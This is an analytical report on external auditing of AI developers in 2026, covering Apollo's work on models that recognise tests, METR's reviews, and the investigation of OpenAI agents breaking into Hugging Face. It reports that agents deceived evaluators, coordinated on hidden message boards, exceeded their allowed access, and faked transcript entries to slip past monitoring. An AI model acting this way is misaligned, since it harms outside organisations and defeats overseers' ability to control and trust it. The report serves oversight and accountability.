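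OpenAI published Apollo's results for GPT-5 a few months later. Across more than 4,600 samples designed to tempt it, the model acted deceptively about 4% of the time, compared with 8% for o3. A helpful-only variant of GPT-5 did so 28% of the time. Readers of the card could see from this that the 4% rate might depend heavily on safety training.

Apollo could not complete its assessment of Opus 4.6. The early versions it received in January 2026 said they might be in a test so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal verdict, and Anthropic said so in the system card. This was more useful to readers than leaving Apollo out, because it showed that a clean result from similar tests would also have meant little. METR raised the same concern about Anthropic's own tests a month later.

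Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), published in May with the auditing research institute AVERI, argues that auditors should now assume that models recognise tests and that this affects the results. Its best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI on o3, which an auditor with ordinary black-box access could not have run. When the researchers removed the model's thoughts about being tested from its reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts.

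Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. When Anthropic suppressed this activity in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outsiders know about these results because Anthropic chose to publish them.

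Apollo asks for access to models' raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune models, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can make a model less aware of tests by steering its activations, Apollo wants outside auditors to be able to do the same. More generally, it proposes that auditors get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative would work equally well.

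Apollo would benefit from these changes, so it is partly arguing for its own work, but much of the evidence comes from developers' own experiments. Equal access would also affect disclosure, since an auditor who could repeat an internal experiment could contradict a selective account of it. It would not help with experiments the auditor doesn't know about. Apollo says developers could protect their secrets by hosting the work in isolated environments, which they would need to start building now.

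### What readers can infer from an auditor's agreement

An auditor can examine secrets that a developer won't publish and tell the public what they imply. In notes on outside risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls this "evidence-laundering", by which he means that a report's conclusion relies on facts the report doesn't state. He doesn't intend the term as an insult. The practice can give readers a better-informed judgement than public evidence would support, while exposing less of the developer's secret information than publishing the evidence would.

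The value of that judgement depends on how likely the auditor would be to agree if the developer were wrong. The numbers in this example are the author's own. Suppose readers think there is an 80% chance that a model's risk is as low as its developer claims. If the claim is true, any auditor agrees 95% of the time. If it is false, an auditor who sees everything agrees 10% of the time, and one who sees only evidence the developer has chosen agrees 60%.

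| What the auditor sees | Chance of agreeing with a false claim | Readers' confidence after the auditor agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10% | 97% |
| Chosen evidence, plus answers to its own questions | 30% | 93% |
| Chosen evidence only | 60% | 86% |

The middle row is based on the assumption that questions halve the auditor's chance of missing a false claim. METR's question about chain-of-thought training shows how questions can reduce that chance even when the auditor can't verify the answers.

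A developer's right to block publication does not by itself make a published agreement less convincing, because the developer would have allowed an agreement to be published anyway. The agreement is less convincing if the auditor softens its conclusions to avoid a veto, or if the developer can hide how many auditors it tried. Suppose the developer secretly asks three independent auditors who see only chosen evidence, and publishes one review that agrees. Readers who understood this would be only 81% confident, barely more than before. Because Anthropic allowed METR to talk about the Opus 4.6 review, it could not hide that review, but it could still have asked another auditor in private.

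Outside reviews also differ in how much of the argument readers can check themselves. METR said redacted material had little influence on its conclusions about Opus 4.6, and marked the places where private information mattered. It also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor reporting before launch would not have had that evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, readers had to rely more on METR's judgement of test scores that OpenAI supplied.

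METR's specific criticisms are easier to trust than its overall agreement. A developer that chooses the evidence METR sees can make agreement more likely, but it has little reason to seek an "Uncertain" judgment on one of its main claims. METR's wish to keep good relations with developers would also tend to discourage criticism, so it probably published its objections despite some pressure to leave them out.

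Auditors face a harder choice when a developer refuses to show them something. If they make their best guess, a developer with an unusually bad secret does better by refusing. If they assume the worst, they recreate the pressure to disclose that drives unraveling, but their ratings may be wrong. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers on safety and initially marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little. Some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible.

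## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and could publish what it liked. Three outside investigators later saw far more of OpenAI's records, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

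### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had reported the attack to law enforcement and blamed an autonomous AI agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer checking on its own data.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's security monitoring flagged odd activity on its internal systems on July 19. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

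OpenAI acted quickly, but it had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face had the server name and could probably have identified OpenAI without help. In this case, *p* and *q* from the earlier arithmetic on fear of exposure were both close to one.

OpenAI took longer to disclose earlier events that no outsider had reported. Since May, agents in training had been using an internal file store as a message board and getting onto the internet when OpenAI meant to keep them off it. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On July 5, they found that agents had taken administrator control of the file store. OpenAI privately reported the software flaw to the store's maker the next day but didn't tell the public about these events until August. It says the leaders handling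 the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, so the delay may reflect internal confusion more than a decision to withhold information.

OpenAI's first public account gave few details. OpenAI said the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable" pre-release model, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026) added that OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a public set of hacking tests, without the usual safeguards, and that the models had worked out that Hugging Face held the answers.

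Outsiders soon asked OpenAI for more information. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said OpenAI "should share far more details". According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also kept revising its account, adding first that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and later that Astra was not involved.

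On July 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that the security company CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers and helping to check OpenAI's technical account. OpenAI also said that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved and publish their own report.

### What the investigators could see

According to The Decoder, METR had just explained that a full investigation of such an incident would need to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, and might take weeks or months. METR and OpenAI agreed on a much narrower investigation.

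METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. As in METR's earlier reviews, the investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models on the evidence. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing that model.

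OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. It also limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry or its planned fixes.

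OpenAI first planned to give the investigators two days on site, but they got six because they kept telling OpenAI what evidence they still lacked.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | What the investigators told OpenAI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | They couldn't draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | These probably covered a minority of the attack |
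| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | These covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |

Before the second visit, the investigators told OpenAI that it could either supply a broader set of records or have them finish sooner and describe the gaps clearly in the report. OpenAI chose the faster option, saying that the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble. To measure the gap, the investigators then tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to agents in their transcripts and succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of them, and invited the investigators back to see a more complete set.

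OpenAI may have wanted the fuller set of records for its own ongoing inquiry. But without those records, the investigators would have published a report saying that they had probably missed most of the attack. Being allowed to report this gap therefore gave them some leverage, even though they could not require OpenAI to hand over the records.

The investigators had nearly complete records for the questions they were asked, but more than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. The agents were unreliable readers. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another summarised a deceptive change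 that an attacking agent had submitted to Hugging Face's code, but its summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate lies from the agents it used but wasn't confident that it would have caught them.

### OpenAI's power over the text

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording that would tell readers where something was missing. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

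Some of the cuts limited what readers could check. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

OpenAI commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR says the investigators knew the report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by the conclusions, but readers can't tell how much more critical the report would otherwise have been.

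### Two accounts on the same day

OpenAI and METR both published on August 26. OpenAI released its technical report with a summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had seen METR's drafts, but METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report.

| | OpenAI's technical report and post | The investigators' report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | No total in the main text | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
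| Aim of the attack | Mainly to find answers to the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Agents that held back | Several examples, no proportion | Over 90% of those already active on the board quickly joined in |
| Tampering with records | No effect on the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see | False entries in about 7% of transcripts, all apparently small trials |
| Missed warnings | Late May, June 27 and July 5 | Outside the agreed scope |
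| Would safeguards have helped? | Current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in | Outside the agreed scope |

The accounts of the agents' aim differ partly in emphasis. OpenAI also explains in its post that many agents already had the answer they needed and carried on because they believed a grader would check how they had got it. METR used AI models to classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. The models labelled about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scoring and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' work. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

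A more important difference concerns the agents that refused. OpenAI quotes several that declined to take part or objected to a tactic, and concludes that some ethical boundaries could remain active. METR also found such cases, but reports that ethical concerns very rarely limited what the agents did. Its scan found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Readers of OpenAI's post alone could not tell how unusual the refusals were.

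METR's and OpenAI's accounts of tampering seem to conflict. METR reports that agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and that some of these false entries appear in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two may be describing different records, but OpenAI had read METR's account and didn't explain the difference in the main text of its report.

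OpenAI also changed how it described the main model. In July it called the model "pre-release", but in August it said the model was a research prototype, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never intended for release. METR repeated the August description, attributing it to OpenAI, and had no remit to check whether the prototype might have contributed to later products, for example by generating training data.

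The last two rows of the table show how the investigation's scope shaped the evidence. OpenAI itself disclosed the missed warnings, which were outside the investigators' remit and among the most damaging facts to emerge that day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them. OpenAI's most reassuring claims were also outside the remit. It said that its monitoring would have caught the attack and that its normal product set-up makes such behaviour over 100 times rarer.

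### Would OpenAI have published these facts anyway?

OpenAI would probably have published much of the technical story without METR. By July 29 it had promised a technical report, and Hugging Face had published its own postmortem, which Fortune (2026) covered that day. In early August, OpenAI revealed in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and had compromised OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had arrived a week earlier, but both subjects were outside their remit.

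OpenAI also knew about the July message board before it made any public statement. On July 20 its staff disabled 311 sections of the file store that agents had used to communicate. OpenAI didn't need an outsider to discover the coordination, though without one it might have said less about the scale.

The totals for agents and messages are harder to judge. OpenAI held the raw data and could have counted them itself, but its own account omits them. It might have preferred not to publish them. The omission might also be a case of crowding out, in which OpenAI left the totals to METR, whose report was coming out the same day.

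The false entries in the transcripts are a better candidate for a presence effect. The investigators did not learn that some of the tampering had worked until their third visit, which resulted from their complaint about missing data. OpenAI also describes tampering attempts, but it gives no count and says they had no effect on the logs that mattered. Someone who read only OpenAI's account would have thought the tampering was less serious.

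It is impossible to tell how much METR influenced OpenAI's own text. OpenAI says the investigators' work "informed its own analysis", and its post describes some of the same exchanges between agents, including one in which an agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. Either METR or OpenAI could have found these exchanges first.

### What the inquiry left out

On September 10 OpenAI told the Australian government that its agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Later that month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had also disclosed that agents probed US government websites over the summer. Neither incident appeared in the August reports' account of the Hugging Face attack.

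Even if the investigators had come across either one, they would have had no mandate to pursue it. Their agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, which METR had listed in July as a question an inquiry could examine. It also excluded whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face. The investigators saw that some of the search terms OpenAI had used to select transcripts referred to outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident, but they left those terms out of their report. The terms don't show that agents had broken into the services, but without them readers couldn't follow up the possibility.

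California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and subpoenaed the company in September. On November 16 he sued it in San Francisco, alleging that its poor safeguards created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found on their own.

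TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the complaint alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, which may refer to the Australian case. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The complaint describes the company's answers as mostly "publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

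No court has tested any of these allegations. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret because, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered the state's detailed questions about the incidents. Some may have been minor escapes that harmed nobody. If the count is accurate, though, the Hugging Face inquiry covered one of at least 80 incidents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He described OpenAI's response to the attack as extensive and transparent, citing the technical report, its notices to affected organisations and the independent report, which he said OpenAI had commissioned and published. METR's report is good evidence that OpenAI let outsiders study one attack closely, but it can't show that OpenAI was open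 about other incidents, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave those out.

The lawsuit may also change what developers disclose after the next incident. California drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures for its case, so a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish less about warnings it had missed. But the state is also suing over what it says OpenAI concealed. If it wins mainly on the concealment claims, developers will see more legal risk in withholding information than in disclosing it.

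## The 2026 agreements to place evaluators inside AI companies

METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI because of one attack. In September 2026, during public debate over the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators a regular place inside their companies.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who would check whether it followed its own safety practices. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters later reported. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Within days, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence", though developers could still protect sensitive information.

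On September 18, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said embedded evaluators would be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. It also said there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

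On September 29, executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord does not specify how the reviews should work, so the companies and their evaluators had to negotiate the terms.

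### Control over the report

On October 5, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, two people familiar with those negotiations told Reuters. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person.

Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they got to know each other. That right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of no editorial control. It is also unclear which rule covers Faculty, because Accenture says Faculty has tested models for some of the leading AI companies but doesn't name them.

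OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This was an improvement on its June terms, which required its communications and legal team to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer's right to redact can still be broad. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A person with experience of such reviews said that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. For example, an auditor may have to describe how a monitoring system works to explain why it fails.

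Too much control over a report can also hurt developers. In the weak-institution model, a report stops persuading readers once they think it likely enough that the sender (here, the developer) dictated it.

### From a bare statement to a full report

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) lists four options for what the public learns from an embedded review. The inferences and examples below are this report's own.

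| What the public gets | What readers can infer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, because they don't know about the review | Any company that quietly left METR's four-company pilot |
| A statement that a review took place | Someone had access, but the result could be anything | METR's right to say that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report |
| A summary | The auditor's main conclusions, without the means to check them | The review of OpenAI's monitoring described below |
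| A detailed report | The conclusions, and how well the published evidence supports them | METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report |

The Opus 4.6 statement was more informative than that because Anthropic allowed it from the start. A developer that can decide after seeing the results whether to announce a review will tend to announce the ones that went well.

OpenAI used the summary option in a pilot that ran from July 21 to August 11, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring of AI agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions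 from monitoring.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the patches.

The delay mattered because OpenAI had said on August 26, two weeks after the pilot ended, that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack. The claim may well be true, since the researchers had assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21 and OpenAI was expanding it during the pilot. But for eight weeks readers had to judge the claim without knowing that outsiders had recently found ways around the monitoring.

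Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least once a quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to its conclusions.

An example shows how much that last condition can matter. Suppose 40 of every 100 reviews find a serious problem, and the developer cuts the finding from half of those reports. The other 60 reviews find nothing serious, but 6 of their reports lose something important to genuine trade secrets. If the auditor can't mention the cuts, readers see 80 reports with no serious problem, although the reviews behind 20 of them (25%) found one.

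If the auditor is allowed to say so whenever the developer removes something important, readers can trust the 54 reports that contain no serious problem and no such statement. In 20 of the 26 reports with a statement (77%), the developer is hiding a problem. The developer therefore gains little from its cuts and might do better to let the auditor publish.

The auditor's statement is weaker evidence of a hidden problem if developers often have legitimate reasons to redact. If trade secrets affected 30 of the 60 clean reports instead of 6, developers would be hiding a problem in only 40% of the reports with a statement. A developer with a broad right to redact can therefore weaken the auditor's warning by making many harmless cuts, so the right has to be narrow even when the auditor can complain about its use.

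### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network.

The table combines OpenAI's descriptions of the work with the evaluators' own announcements. It also includes Faculty for comparison, but the Faculty entries are based on what Anthropic said in September, before settling the details.

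| Evaluator | Subject | Duration | Models and records | Company staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Ongoing | Access "comparable to an employee's" | Direct conversations |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; code, training data and flagged behaviour | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
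| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not stated |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought, selected tests and past transcripts | Researchers who can provide context |
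| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated |

The agreements give evaluators much more access than a week of testing through an API. For example, METR can sample versions of a model from different points in training, which could show when an unwanted behaviour began. Apollo can examine whether training rewarded the behaviour it is looking for. In 2025, METR had to ask OpenAI about GPT-5's training and take the answers largely on trust.

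The access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research had asked for access equivalent to an employee's in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The access it received covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

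METR's assignment is also narrower than it wanted. In October, METR published a proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at a developer. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed work is "less expansive" than that proposal, as Mother Jones reported. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and the two have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring. The footnote may be a small presence effect, because readers could already compare the agreement with METR's published proposal.

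*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, makes the more basic objection that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the main job Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators.

The rules on publication also vary between the evaluators.

| Evaluator | What the developer can remove or block | What the evaluator can say about its limits |
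|---|---|---|
| Faculty | Not settled in September | Not settled in September |
| Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Which questions it couldn't assess, and how redactions affected its conclusions |
| METR and Goodfire | Confidential information | Whether OpenAI made major redactions, under the general practice it described to Reuters |
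| Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and every result about an internal-only model | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Apollo calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot.

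Transluce accepted the most serious restriction on findings. It can test at least one internal-only model but can't publish the results. If it found the tendencies behind the Hugging Face attack in another unreleased prototype, the public would not learn about them from Transluce's report.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would learn of a bad finding by Transluce, because it gets the complete, unredacted findings. It is an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's non-profit, reports that trial evidence showed the committee had formally asked for model delays twice. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee's members can act on a bad finding, but they may fix the problem or delay the model without disclosing either.

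Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Its work could make models safer while changing OpenAI's disclosures very little.

### Staff who talk to auditors

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in early October, while the companies were still negotiating terms with evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak believed the real reason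 was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, warned that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

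OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their public letter. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

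Without the details of the alleged violations, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety group, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If so, the two sides disagree mainly about whether the contact was proper. Even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers, an employee who answers an auditor's questions now has reason to worry about what they are allowed to share.

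Auditors can use records to answer the questions they think to ask, but employees can suggest better questions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, is quoted as saying that staff "help you find your blind spots".

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how fear and access rules combine. Ten employees know about a problem that isn't in the auditor's records, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it if the auditor gets to talk to them.

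| | Each employee has a 20% chance of mentioning it | Fear reduces that to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor can talk to all ten | 89% chance of hearing about it | 65% |
| The auditor can talk to three | 49% | 27% |

The calculation assumes that each employee decides independently. In practice, a dismissal frightens many employees at once, so talking to more of them would help less than the first row implies. If the developer picks the three employees, it could also choose people who know less about the problem.

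Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI selects the staff Apollo's evaluators may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the approved list.

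Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule could sometimes increase disclosure. Apollo can use an employee's remark to ask the company a specific question, and such questions can lead a company to disclose a lot, as happened when METR asked Anthropic about chain-of-thought training.

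But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI also learns that somebody has been talking. With a short list of approved staff, OpenAI might easily guess who. Employees who foresee this may withhold the facts that Apollo couldn't find any other way. Apollo could protect them by waiting to ask until it had talked to several people, or by first looking for a record that showed the same thing.

### Independence and trade secrets

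Critics first point to the power that the companies hold over their evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who work there, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The companies' power puts pressure on evaluators even when the evaluators have full control of the text.

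SecureBio's experience with OpenAI shows how little leverage an evaluator may have. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give the non-profit, which tests models' biology skills, five business days with Astra before release, but gave it four. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, says in its AEF-1 standard that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. Transluce plans to document its own working conditions under the same standard.

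Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are a second concern. On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They said evaluation organisations shouldn't have other significant commercial business with AI companies, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture is also helping Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, though it thinks funding should eventually come from a common pool or governments.

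Anthropic's business may not count as significant for Accenture, which has revenue of about $70 billion a year. But Accenture earns money when its clients adopt Anthropic's products, and a damaging safety report could make those products harder to sell. The arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat, where each factory chose and paid its auditor, but Accenture's income from those clients gives it a second reason to want a good result.

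Transluce, like METR, takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR is also in talks to take part, at its own expense, in embedded evaluation at Anthropic.

The companies' main argument concerns trade secrets. A researcher who spends months around a developer's training code and unreleased models will remember what they saw, and may later work at a rival. Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site evaluators are likely to see more sensitive material than remote ones, sometimes by accident. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

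The second measure has a drawback, because an auditor who works at several developers can learn what normal practice looks like and notice when one company falls short of it. Cooling-off periods between assignments, which OpenAI has included in its protocols, would still allow some of this comparison.

Security can also be a reason to hold back a finding, such as METR and Redwood's monitoring exploit, until the developer has fixed the problem. Working on site reduces other security risks. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

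These are good arguments for monitoring evaluators, limiting what they can take away and delaying publication of some details. They are much weaker arguments for letting the developer approve an evaluator's conclusions, or for stopping the evaluator from saying that the developer has removed something important, since saying so gives competitors almost no useful information. OpenAI didn't let METR and Redwood make such a statement about the summer pilot, but by November it had agreed to let Apollo and Transluce do so.

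## Laws that set auditors' access and what must be published

The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic work under private agreements that a developer can decline to renew. A law could give auditors access that a developer can't withdraw and require the developer to publish the auditors' findings. The laws in place in November 2026 do only part of this, and the strongest audit requirement doesn't take effect until 2028.

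| Law | Access for outsiders | What the developer must publish about outside checks | Largest penalty for the developer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Appropriate access for evaluators; the European Commission can demand access to a model | A summary of its report on the model, where this helps to assess or reduce risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
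| California SB 53 | None by right | How far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None by right | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | All necessary materials, for the auditor | A summary and a redacted copy of each yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, audits January 2028 |
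| California SB 813 | None by right | Nothing | None | January 2027, criteria for auditors due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | None by right | Nothing | None | Registry of auditors by January 2029 |

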